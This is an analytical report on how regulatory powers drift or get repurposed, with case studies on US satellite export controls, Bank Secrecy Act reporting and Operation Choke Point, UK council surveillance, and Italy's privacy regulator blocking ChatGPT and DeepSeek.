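In its defense act for fiscal 2010, Congress asked Defense and State to assess the risk of taking satellites off the Munitions List. In their 2012 assessment, the two departments recommended giving the president back the power to decide whether satellites stay on the list. They wanted to move ordinary communications satellites, less capable imaging satellites and most of their parts to Commerce. BIS, which is part of Commerce, stood to gain from the move, so its complaints about State's rules deserve some suspicion. State's evidence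 is more credible because State was proposing to give up its own authority.

In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 applications to export satellite parts to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without changes and 4% with conditions, and denied or returned 0.3%. So officials were spending time on sales they nearly always allowed. Foreign companies could often buy equivalent parts elsewhere, and when they did, American officials no longer learned what those companies were building.

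Defense and State still saw some risk, since even an ordinary satellite could give a country with little experience in space its first military communications. The departments wanted a presumption of denial for China and other embargoed countries, with no exemption for satellites that contained only a few American parts. A European satellite with one specially designed American connector would still need a license to go to China. They also wanted State to keep control of launch services and failure investigations, since advice from American engineers could help a foreign military more than a part it had to reverse-engineer.

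In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2013, Congress restored the president's power to move satellites from State's licensing to Commerce's. The act also required officials to deny exports of the transferred items to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. State and Commerce published new rules in May 2014, and most of the changes took effect that November. Commerce took over ordinary communications satellites and hundreds of thousands of specific parts, many of which exporters could send to close allies without a license. State kept military and intelligence satellites and a short list of critical technologies.

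### Whether this was scope drift

Congress chose State in a public vote because it knew that State gave security priority over trade. It wrote in the act that satellites were militarily sensitive and belonged under the same controls as munitions. An agency that carries out such an order is not expanding its own rule, so on this view the transfer was simply a policy that many people came to regret.

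But Congress wrote only part of the controls' breadth into the law. The act defined "related items" as a short list that included fuel, test equipment, replacement parts and the hardware that joins a satellite to its rocket. State already controlled most other parts, which it had kept in 1992. Defense and State nevertheless read the act as preventing the president from releasing any of them. The text does not clearly require this, and a narrower reading might have allowed the release of many parts before 2013.

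The see-through rule and the license requirements for friendly countries came from an arms-control system that covers every destination, while Congress was mainly worried about China's missiles. That concern could justify checking whether a part sold to France would end up on a Chinese rocket, but it is a weak reason to require a license for nearly every part that stayed in France. Satellites therefore came under controls that Congress's concern only partly explained, much as encryption had come under sanctions meant for arms. Members of Congress could have foreseen this, since the State Department had licensed satellites the same way before 1992.

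Congress ordered the transfer and the State Department did little to widen the controls itself, so the transfer was not scope drift. The years that followed fit Mahoney and Thelen's sense of drift better, because the rule did not change after 1999 while foreign manufacturers caught up and once-sensitive satellites became ordinary commercial goods. Officials could remove other dual-use items from the Munitions List as those items became ordinary, but they could not remove satellites until Congress changed the law.

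## Bank secrecy and customer-identification rules in the United States since 1970

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 reduces secrecy, despite its name, by requiring American banks to keep records of their customers' transactions and report some of them to the government. Congress approved most of the law's later expansion, as it did the satellite transfer, but left much of the daily work to private companies. Banks, whose main job is to make a profit, have to judge which of their customers look suspicious. Officials have since proposed similar customer checks for companies that rent out computing power.

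### The first purpose and the duty

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because members were worried about criminals who hid money in secret foreign accounts and moved it through ordinary banks. The act's stated purpose was to require reports and records with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted this clause in 1974, when it upheld the act in *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz*. A dissent quoted Senator William Proxmire, who wrote the Senate's version of the bill and had a narrower aim, "to reduce the incidence of white-collar crime".

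The act's stated purpose was therefore broad from the start, since nearly any federal investigation is criminal, tax or regulatory. Congress also let the Treasury decide much of the act's scope. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that the penalties applied only to violations of the Treasury's regulations, so without regulations the act would have imposed no penalties.

Under today's rules, a bank must identify a customer who opens an account and monitor the account. If the customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank files a currency transaction report, even if nothing looks wrong. If a transaction of $5,000 or more looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report. Both reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that collects financial intelligence and lets investigators search it.

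FinCEN can fine banks, but supervisors whose main job is to keep banks sound do most of the checking. They include the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. GAO noted in 2020 that the law can require supervisors to take formal action over some weaknesses in a bank's anti-laundering program. When in doubt, it is safer for a bank to report a customer, because missing a required report breaks a rule and reporting an innocent customer generally doesn't.

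### Drugs, terrorism and company ownership

In 1986 Congress made money laundering a federal crime and banned customers from splitting up deposits to avoid a report. According to FinCEN's *BSA Timeline*, Congress was looking for new ways to fight drug trafficking. Congress soon also required car dealers and people who handle real estate closings to report large cash payments. It added suspicious activity reports in 1992, and in 1994 it required check cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses to register with the government.

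After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which made financing terrorism a crime and strengthened customer-identification rules. According to FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, the Act also required all financial institutions to run anti-laundering programs. The Treasury then applied reporting duties to casinos, securities brokers, insurers and mutual funds, and required jewelers to set up anti-laundering programs. FinCEN said several of these steps protected the industries, although they also gave them more work.

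Congress also changed the purpose of the reports when it amended the U.S. Code's *Declaration of purpose* in October 2001, adding intelligence work "to protect against international terrorism". The U.S. Code now omits the word "international" and lists further aims, including preventing money laundering and tracking money meant to promote crime, so the system is now meant to prevent crime as well as give investigators evidence.

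In 2016 the Treasury issued a regulation that generally requires banks to identify the people who own a company when it opens an account. Banks had to comply from May 2018. This requirement meets the test for closing a loophole, because criminals could otherwise avoid the original customer-identification rules by hiding behind a company.

Most of these additions are what Mahoney and Thelen call layering. They are not scope drift, because Congress openly voted for the new purposes. The $10,000 limit better fits what Mahoney and Thelen call drift. The Treasury set it in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and adjusting the limit for inflation would have cut the number of currency reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. No vote was needed for a rule aimed at very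 large cash payments to cover the sale of a used car.

### How many reports officials use

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In fiscal 2022, the figures were 4.3 million and 20.6 million.

Investigators open few of the currency reports. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million from 2014 through 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal, according to a GAO study described in RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Some agencies search copies in their own systems, but even counting those, the reports agencies opened in 2023 came to less than 3% of the ten-year total. The use of suspicious activity reports is harder to measure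 because law enforcement agencies mostly don't record whether a report was useful, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

The reports help solve crimes, which is the main defense of the system. In fiscal 2025, Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases. Over three years, 88.6% of the investigations they recommended for prosecution had at least one filing linked to the main suspect. In fiscal 2025, the FBI arrested 5,957 people tied to reports.

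These figures show that investigators consult the reports routinely, but not how many cases would have failed without them. A suspect who runs a cash business will have filings whether or not they matter to the case. A stricter measure is the share of cases that began with a report, which was 11.7% for the tax investigators. This measure is too strict, though, because a report can also supply the missing evidence in a case that began with a tip.

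According to the IRS (2026), suspicious activity reports started 89.3% of the tax investigations that began with a filing, while currency reports started 9.2%. Currency reports therefore started about 1% of all new investigations. Banks file many more currency reports, so each one was roughly 40 times less likely to start a case than a suspicious activity report. This evidence supports keeping suspicious activity reports and raising the limit for currency reports. FinCEN estimated, according to GAO, that doubling the limits for both reports would have cut currency reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018.

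Investigators use the system mostly for its older purposes. In fiscal 2025 they sent 1,065 requests through FinCEN asking banks to look for particular people's accounts, and 58 of these concerned terrorism. About 15% of the FBI's international terrorism investigations had links to reports, compared with 48% in its program against organized drug crime. However, a terrorist plot can cost little, and even one useful report could matter a great deal.

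### The bank's choice

Suppose an account earns a bank $300 a year, and the bank estimates a 1-in-100,000 chance each year that it will be fined $10 million for poor checks on the customer. The expected fine is $10 million divided by 100,000, or $100 a year, so the bank keeps the account. If the chance rises above 3 in 100,000, the expected fine exceeds the profit, and the bank is better off closing the account.

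If a supervisor then describes the customer's whole trade as high-risk, and the bank raises its estimate of the chance of a fine to 1 in 20,000, the expected fine becomes $500. The bank could spend $250 a year on closer checks to bring the chance back down, but that would use up most of its profit on the account.

| Situation | Profit | Cost of checks | Expected fine | Result of keeping the account |
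|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | $300 | $0 | $100 | $200 gain |
| Same customer, trade now called high-risk | $300 | $0 | $500 | $200 loss |
| High-risk trade, with closer checks | $300 | $250 | $100 | $50 loss |

The bank closes the account although the customer's behavior hasn't changed and, even at the higher estimate, only one such account in 20,000 would lead to a fine in a given year. Having no bank might cost the customer thousands of dollars, but the bank doesn't count that loss.

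Instead of closing the account, the bank could charge $50 more to pay for the checks. Customers who can afford the higher fee may keep their accounts, and closures should fall mainly on those who bring in little money. But a bank that can't estimate the risk, or fears that a supervisor will fault it for keeping the customer, may prefer to close the account whatever fee it could charge.

The same reasoning applies to reports. If a suspicious activity report costs $100 in staff time, and not filing it carries a 1-in-50,000 chance of a $10 million fine, the expected fine is $200. So the bank files the report even if it is almost sure the customer is innocent.

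Fines are rare and very large. FinCEN imposed three in fiscal 2025, on TD Bank, the cash-transport company Brink's and a California casino. They totaled over $1.3 billion, while about 335,000 institutions and other filers sent it reports. Spread evenly, the fines would come to about $3,900 per filer, or 39 cents an account for a bank with 10,000 accounts. Supervisors and prosecutors can impose penalties of their own, but the average risk is still far too small to justify closing an ordinary account. A bank closes accounts when somebody gives it reason to think one kind of customer is much riskier than the rest.

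### Operation Choke Point

In November 2012 lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Division proposed a way to fight consumer fraud, later named Operation Choke Point. Dishonest merchants reached customers' bank accounts through payment processors, companies that pass payments between merchants and banks. The lawyers reasoned that they could stop the fraud by pressuring the banks. From February to August 2013 the department issued 60 subpoenas, 20 of them to banks that the FDIC supervised, according to *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015), an audit by the FDIC's inspector general.

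The department relied on a 1989 law against fraud that affects banks, rather than on the Bank Secrecy Act. Congress had passed the law after many savings banks failed. In an internal memorandum, department officials admitted that the relevant section "was not designed principally to address consumer fraud" and that the banks under investigation had lost nothing. They argued that the risks of serving a fraudulent merchant were enough to "affect" a bank. This was conversion, because the department used a law meant to protect banks to make them police their customers.

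The House Oversight Committee's *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), written by the staff of its Republican majority, made the memorandum public. The staff also found that the department had focused on payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans due at the borrower's next payday. These loans were legal in many states. In settlement talks, the department had proposed that banks stop doing business with whole categories of lawful companies. In September 2013, officials reported that many banks had stopped handling payments for online payday lenders, and called this "a significant accomplishment". They recognized that banks might also have dropped honest lenders, but thought those lenders should solve the problem themselves by persuading the banks.

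A trade group for lenders and check cashers gave Congress some of the letters in which banks closed its members' accounts. Bank of Hawaii blamed the rising expense of serving such businesses. Hancock Bank wrote that it could not provide the "heightened scrutiny" that regulators required for money service businesses. Both explanations fit the worked example, in which the cost of compliance checks makes the account unprofitable. But the group chose which letters to submit, so they don't show how common the closures were. Hancock's reason would also have applied without the Justice Department's operation.

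In a 2011 article for banks, the FDIC had also listed types of merchants that it associated with high-risk activity, including gun sellers and coin dealers alongside Ponzi schemes and racist materials. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014) concluded that officials had meant the list to influence banks and had discussed how to make them "get the message". The FDIC's inspector general disagreed, finding no evidence that the agency had used the list to choose which banks to pressure and calling the agency's role in the Justice Department's operation "inconsequential".

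The inspector general did find that FDIC staff had used informal persuasion, which examiners call moral suasion, to discourage banks from serving payday lenders. In two written cases, their main stated concern was reputation risk, the chance that a customer would give the bank a bad name. Staff believed that the agency's leaders disliked payday lending, and this predated Operation Choke Point. The FDIC's guidance of 2003 and 2005 and the supervision that followed had led the few FDIC-supervised banks that made payday loans to stop in 2006.

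The FDIC went further against refund anticipation loans, which were legal loans made against a customer's expected tax refund. Three banks it supervised offered them. When one bank refused to stop, the FDIC sent hundreds of examiners to make unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states. By April 2012 all three banks had stopped offering the loans. In a later review the inspector general called the agency's methods "aggressive and unprecedented", according to ABA Banking Journal (2016), a bankers' trade magazine. Officials in Washington had also pressed examiners to give two of the banks lower ratings.

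The FDIC had legal authority over both unsound banking and consumer protection, which is why the inspector general thought it had acted within its powers. But if the FDIC's real objection was to what the loans did to borrowers, it should not have cited reputation risk to banks. An agency that judges whether banks are sound could describe almost any unpopular customer as a threat to soundness.

The inspector general's count of cases is probably too low. The FDIC later hired a law firm to review the matter. In *Review of the FDIC Supervisory Approach Toward Banks Servicing "High-Risk List" Merchants*, Wainstein (2020) found that auditors had searched a huge collection of e-mails with Outlook's ordinary search function. Examiners had also kept few records of what they told banks in conversation. A former regional director said a superior had told him and his colleagues to make banks plan their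 exit from payday business. The superior denied it, and the auditors did not try to establish who was right. Wainstein also found no written legal analysis to support the FDIC's efforts.

### How the operation ended

The FDIC withdrew its list in July 2014. From January 2015, staff needed written approval from a regional director before recommending that a bank close a deposit account, and could not base the recommendation on reputation risk alone. When the agency issued *Statement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* in May 2019, regional directors had reported no such recommendations. The new rule probably deterred staff, though a ban on informal suggestions is hard to check.

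An internal Justice Department inquiry concluded in July 2015 that the department's lawyers had held negative opinions of payday lenders but had not abused their authority, according to American Banker's *Choke Point Lawyers Treated Lenders Properly*. Operation Choke Point formally ended under the next administration. ABA Banking Journal's *Justice Department Formally Ends 'Operation Choke Point'* (2017) reported that the department told Congress in a letter of August 16, 2017, that all the bank investigations were over and that it would not repeat them.

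Payday lenders sued the banking regulators over Operation Choke Point in June 2014. They settled with the FDIC in May 2019, when it acknowledged that some employees had broken its policies on payday lenders. They also dropped their case against the OCC, which denied taking part in the operation and conceded nothing. The lawsuit lasted almost five years, so it could do little for a business that had lost its bank account in 2013.

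### Fair banking and reputation risk since 2025

*Executive Order 14331* (Trump, 2025) cited Operation Choke Point as proof that regulators had pushed banks to drop lawful customers. The order, dated August 7, 2025, gave regulators 180 days to remove reputation risk from their guidance and manuals, as far as the law allowed. It also told them to look for banks that had refused customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities the banks disfavored for political reasons, and to fine or discipline those banks where the law permitted.

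On April 7, 2026, the OCC and FDIC adopted a rule that bars them from criticizing a bank or acting against it because of reputation risk (OCC, *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026). The agencies argued that reputation risk does not predict bank failures and that there is no clear evidence that supervising it has prevented losses (Winthrop & Weinstine, *OCC and FDIC Codify the Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk*, 2026). The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February.

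The rule removes the argument FDIC staff used against payday lenders, but banks still face fines for poor anti-laundering checks and the cost of doing the checks. In the worked example, if the bank still believed the customer was risky, it would close the account even after the supervisor withdrew the label.

The order changes the calculation because a bank can now also be punished for closing an account. If the bank in the example saw a 1-in-50,000 chance of a $10 million fine for closing the account, the expected cost would be $200, and it would rather keep the account and lose $50 on closer checks. That would help lawful customers whom banks would otherwise drop as a precaution. But supervisors whose main job is keeping banks sound would then be using the same powers to decide whether a bank had political reasons for refusing a customer, and the president, not Congress, gave them that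 task.

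## Surveillance powers used by local councils in the United Kingdom

British officials who wanted to follow someone secretly were supposed to fill in a form, so their reasons are better documented than those of American bank examiners, who often pressed banks in conversation and kept few records of it. In 2012 Parliament restricted how local councils could use these surveillance powers, which allows a comparison of the years before and after.

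### The Act and who could use it

The *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* set rules for public bodies that intercept messages, obtain records of them, watch people secretly, use undercover sources or demand the keys to encrypted data. It let officials authorize surveillance for purposes well beyond fighting terrorism, including preventing or detecting crime, preventing disorder, protecting public health and collecting taxes. Even so, people often called it an anti-terrorism law. Solicitors Journal's *Council slammed over use of surveillance powers*, for example, reported that the Act had extended councils' powers so that they could fight terrorism.

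Following somebody without an authorization was not in itself unlawful. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets officials intrude on private life only if they have a legal basis and a good reason. An authorization under the Act made surveillance "lawful for all purposes", so it protected the officials who filled in the form.

Councils mostly used directed surveillance, which means secretly watching people for a particular investigation in a way likely to reveal private information. They could also use covert human intelligence sources, people who form or maintain a relationship with someone to pass on information secretly. Councils could obtain some communications data, such as records of who owned a phone number, but they could not listen to calls or carry out intrusive surveillance, which takes place inside homes and private vehicles.

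The Act let ministers decide by order which officials could approve surveillance and for what reasons. A 2003 order let council officials as junior as service managers approve it. The order also allowed councils in England and Wales to use surveillance only to prevent or detect crime or to prevent disorder, while Scottish councils could still use it for a wider range of reasons. By 2010, the bodies with some of these powers included the Health and Safety Executive, the Food Standards Agency and the Driving Standards Agency.

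### The family in Poole

In January 2008 Jenny Paton applied for a place for one of her children at an oversubscribed primary school in Poole, England. The family owned one property inside the school's catchment area and another outside it, and had lived in both. Two people phoned the council to complain. The second, on February 8, alleged that Paton had boasted of getting the place by pretending to live at the property inside the catchment area, and that someone had left lights on there to make it look occupied. Paton's driving license and car insurance papers did not settle where the family lived, and the council had to send out its offers on March 14.

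The same day, the head of children's services asked for permission to watch the family, and the head of legal services granted it. The officials wrote on the form that the address was fraudulent, although the surveillance was meant to find out whether it was. They cited national security, a ground English councils could no longer use, and did not name a crime. For three weeks an education officer checked both properties daily, usually by driving past. He once followed Paton and her children along ten roads to a school. He saw the family's car at the first address only once and concluded that they lived at the other. The council nevertheless decided that they had been living in the catchment area on January 11, the date that counted, and offered the child the place. Four days later officials told the parents about the surveillance.

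Paton complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance by public bodies. The council argued that giving a false address could be a crime under the Fraud Act 2006. In *Ms. Jenny Paton and others vs. Poole Borough Council* (2010), the tribunal did not decide that question. It found that the council's purpose had been to check where the family lived and refuse the school place if the claim was false. The application form had not mentioned prosecution, and the only threatened penalty was loss of the place.

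The tribunal also found the surveillance disproportionate, because officials had targeted three children, aged 3 to 10, whom nobody suspected of a crime. The council had not considered alternatives, such as interviewing the parents, before deciding that surveillance was necessary. The tribunal declared the authorization invalid and held that the council had breached the family's right to private life. The family did not ask for money.

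This was conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. The words "preventing or detecting crime" stayed the same while Poole council used them to enforce its admissions policy, much as FDIC staff used reputation risk to object to loans they disliked for other reasons.

The ruling was a weak limit on council surveillance. The judges said that other facts or a new criminal offense could lead to a different result, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) warned that councils might watch families for similar reasons again. Poole had done so on two other occasions, according to The Independent's *Council defends 'minimal' spying*, though its cabinet had decided to stop before the tribunal ruled. The ruling came about ten years after the Act and was the tribunal's first published ruling on a council's use of the surveillance powers, according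 to the Law Gazette. People rarely complain about surveillance they don't know about, and Paton knew only because the council had told her.

### How councils judged their own requests

The Act required the approving official to believe that the surveillance was necessary and proportionate. In a council, that official was a colleague of the person requesting it, and the council was responsible for solving the problem under investigation.

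Sir Christopher Rose, the Chief Surveillance Commissioner, oversaw how public bodies used these powers. In the Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* (2009), he reported that some councils were still approving surveillance on grounds they had not been allowed to use since 2003, and that many of their reasons had little to do with crimes that a court would try. He explained that councils were tempted to do this because they had a duty to deal with minor offenses that mattered a great deal to residents, and they needed evidence to do it.

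Councils used the Act to investigate litter, as Solicitors Journal reported, and newspapers reported that they also used it against dog owners who failed to clean up. It is hard to say how often, because Rose did not publish figures for individual bodies. He thought they could mislead, and he saw no benefit in a more detailed breakdown.

Sir Paul Kennedy, the commissioner responsible for communications data, found that councils were not using that data to investigate trivial offenses such as dog fouling, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Report praises council use of communications data for investigations*. But officials can investigate dog fouling by watching a park, without phone records, so his finding is weak evidence of how councils used directed surveillance.

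Rose was satisfied that public bodies generally used the powers properly, and thought most treated them as a last resort. His view deserves weight because his staff read the files, but they read only a sample, and he had no enforcement powers. He also objected when ministers urged public bodies not to use the powers against particular activities that the law plainly covered. He argued that if the government did not want officials to use a power, Parliament should remove it.

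### What Parliament changed in 2012

The coalition government that took office in 2010 promised to restrict councils' surveillance powers, and Parliament passed the Protection of Freedoms Act in 2012. From November 2012, councils in England and Wales needed a magistrate's approval to use directed surveillance or a covert source. For directed surveillance, the suspected crime also generally had to carry a possible prison sentence of at least six months. Littering and dog fouling are punishable only by fines, so councils could no longer get authorization to use directed surveillance to investigate them.

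The six-month threshold would not have stopped Poole, because the only crime its officials had considered was fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison. A magistrate might have stopped them by asking why they wanted to follow the children or why nobody had interviewed the parents.

Prior approval by an outsider, which lawmakers could also require under AI rules, works only if the outsider understands the law. Most magistrates are volunteers without legal training. They rejected 2 of 142 requests in the first five months, according to the Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* (2013), and 26 of 517, or 5%, in the first full year, as Rose recorded in the 2014 report. One magistrate had approved surveillance after it took place, and another had signed a form containing the details of a different case. A third said he could not foresee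 the council ever needing the power, and Rose feared this would encourage councils to look for a more sympathetic magistrate.

The rule may have had an effect despite the low rejection rate, since officials may have stopped making requests that they could not defend to a stranger.

### Authorizations before and after

Before 2012, the commissioners' reports combined councils' directed surveillance figures with those of every other public body outside law enforcement. These bodies granted 9,894 authorizations in the year to March 2009. Government departments granted more than half of them, so councils granted fewer than 5,000. The total for all these bodies had fallen about 35%, to 6,455, by the year to March 2012, before the new limits took effect.

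The largest user was the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits and investigates benefit fraud. Rose reported its share separately in the Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* (2012), and again in 2013 and 2014. When the department is excluded, councils account for a larger share of the remaining use.

| Year to March | Law enforcement | Department for Work and Pensions | Other public bodies, including councils |
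|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 12,015 | 4,309 | 2,146 |
| 2013 | 9,515 | 3,902 | 1,925 |
| 2014 | 9,664 | about 3,220 | about 1,190 |

The figures in the last column fell by 10% in the year to March 2013, which included five months under the new limits, and by 38% in the first full year. Figures for the department, which did not need a magistrate's approval, fell by 9% and then by about 17%. Law enforcement figures rose slightly in the second year. The share of public bodies that sent in their figures rose from 87% to 97%, so the true fall in the last column was probably a little larger.

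In 2017 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) took over this oversight. IPCO counted 233 council authorizations from April to December of that year, or about 310 a year. The number was 327 in 2019 and dropped to 156 in 2020, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The pandemic probably explains that drop, because the number for national regulators and similar bodies fell further. Council authorizations rose to 225 in 2022 and were 206 in 2024, roughly one for every two councils.

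### Other explanations for the fall

Rose avoided crediting the 2012 Act with the decline. In the year before it took effect, his inspectors found many councils reluctant to authorize any covert surveillance, because of hostile press coverage and uncertainty about the coming law. Councils had also lost much of their funding and often told inspectors that they could no longer justify the cost of staff and equipment. In addition, the Department for Work and Pensions increasingly authorized the benefit-fraud surveillance that councils had once approved themselves, which would have moved cases from the table's last column to the one before it.

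Publicity and budget cuts can explain the decline up to 2012. But neither changed suddenly that winter, so the limits probably contributed to the steeper fall in their first full year. Officials in one borough authorized surveillance 47 times between 2010 and the change in the law, and not once in the next 16 months.

Authorizations can fall without surveillance falling. Rose suspected in 2012 that some councils were watching people without authorization. The new threshold gave them another reason to do so, since they could no longer get authorization to watch someone over a lesser offense. Rose advised councils that still thought such surveillance necessary to keep similar records anyway, but those cases would not appear in his figures. In the year to March 2014, bodies outside law enforcement reported only four irregularities to him. This is weak evidence that they followed the rules, because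 he suspected that some did not notice or report their mistakes.

### What enforcement lost

The offenses continued after the surveillance stopped. Councils sent out more neighborhood wardens and worked more with other organizations and private companies. Rose expected some of these alternatives to cost more. Open methods can also affect more people, since a camera that records a street all day films everyone who passes. Some offenses are hard to detect with open methods, and Rose's main example was benefit fraud.

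The law did not require councils to record what their surveillance had achieved, so there is no good estimate of how many offenders they used to catch this way, or how many they have missed since. Rose had suggested in 2009 that councils keep such records, partly so that they could answer inaccurate criticism.

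## Italy's data-protection authority and access to chatbots

In March 2023, the president of Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), signed an order that led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the whole country. The Garante enforces privacy law and had not been given the job of deciding which chatbots Italians could use. The president alone signed the order, whereas in England after 2012 a council officer needed a magistrate's approval to have someone followed.

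### The power to stop processing

The Garante's main job is to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016 to protect people's personal data. The GDPR covers nearly every organization that handles such data, including foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A company must have a legal basis for using the data, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest of its own.

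Each EU member state has an authority that can fine companies, order changes, or ban them from processing data, temporarily or permanently. In urgent cases the president of Italy's authority, the Garante, can act alone, but the order lapses unless the four-member board ratifies it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). A ban on processing users' data shuts down a chatbot, which can't answer without processing what the user types, whereas a shop banned from processing customer data can still sell things over the counter.

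### The ChatGPT order

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante opened an inquiry after reading press reports. On March 30 its president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

The Garante objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. It also objected that OpenAI had not told people about the collection, that ChatGPT sometimes got facts about them wrong, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

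OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Because OpenAI could sort users by location, other countries kept the service. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had to switch its models off for everyone.

Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer, complained in a mailing-list message quoted by Benedetto (2023) that the order did not explain why the matter was too urgent for the full board. The board met OpenAI's managers by video on April 5 and ratified the order on April 8, so waiting for the board would have taken about nine days, when ChatGPT had already been available for four months.

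### The conditions for its return

The Garante listed nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Most of them were about personal data. OpenAI had to:

- explain how it used people's data for training, including to those who had never used ChatGPT, and show the notice to users before they registered;
- let people object to this use, and correct or delete false statements about them;
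- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- pay for a campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites to tell people about these rights.

The other two conditions were about age. When the service reopened, OpenAI had to ask users in Italy their age and turn away those who were too young. By May 31 it also had to submit a plan for age verification that would keep out children under 13 and older minors without a parent's consent.

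OpenAI met the conditions due by the end of April, and ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after the block.

The age conditions partly fit the purpose of privacy law, which gives children's data special protection. But Italian law lets children consent to an online service's use of their data from age 14, while the Garante wanted parental consent up to 18. It was also worried about what the chatbot would tell children, which is a question of content rather than privacy. Age verification can also reduce privacy, because adults may have to hand over more data to prove their age.

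### What the block did to software developers

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) measured the effect on 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in activity among 1,786 users in Italy with the change among users in Austria and France over the same days.

Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days, about half the average of 2.4%. The effect had disappeared by the third working day. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, and no measure changed significantly among users who listed no organization. The sample had about 960 Italians with an organization, so the drop amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release each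 day.

Many Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose roughly 10% over the week.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant fall in overall output. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced users resolved fewer reported problems. One explanation is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023 and beginners failed to notice.

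The larger study is better evidence, so the 50% fall deserves little weight. Both studies cover the first days of a block on an early chatbot, when GitHub's AI coding assistant was still available. A block on current models, which can do much more of programmers' work, would probably disrupt their work far more.

### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante continued its inquiry after ChatGPT returned. On November 2, 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training, had told people too little, had not reported the March 2023 breach to the Garante and had launched without age checks. It also found that OpenAI had not run the campaign required in 2023.

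The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled this decision on March 18, 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an EU base answers mainly to the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But Ireland's authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began formal proceedings. The judge held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland.

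The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. *Establish, Then Escape?* counters that Ireland probably can't punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there, so perhaps no authority can.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) noted that no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. When the ruling came out, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal.

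OpenAI had challenged only the fine and the campaign, so the judge did not rule on the 2023 block. The judge could hardly have ruled out another block, because the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures in an emergency. The ruling therefore weakened the Garante's power to fine companies more than its power to cut off a service.

The Garante has also bypassed the one-stop shop. In November 2026 it fined Meta €805 million because Facebook's Android app could read photos on users' phones without proper consent. Meta argued that only Ireland could act. The Garante replied that it was applying the ePrivacy rules, which protect people's devices and have no one-stop shop, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Maxi-multa da 805 milioni di euro per Meta, l'azienda prepara il ricorso*. The case was not about AI training, and Meta said it would appeal. If the fine stands, the Garante could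 use the same argument against a chatbot app that reads files on a phone.

### DeepSeek and later orders

On January 28, 2025, after a complaint from a consumer group, the Garante gave the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek 20 days to explain what data they collected and why, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. They replied on January 30 that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The same day, the Garante found the reply wholly inadequate and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, as Garante Privacy (2025) announced. This time the full board made the decision.

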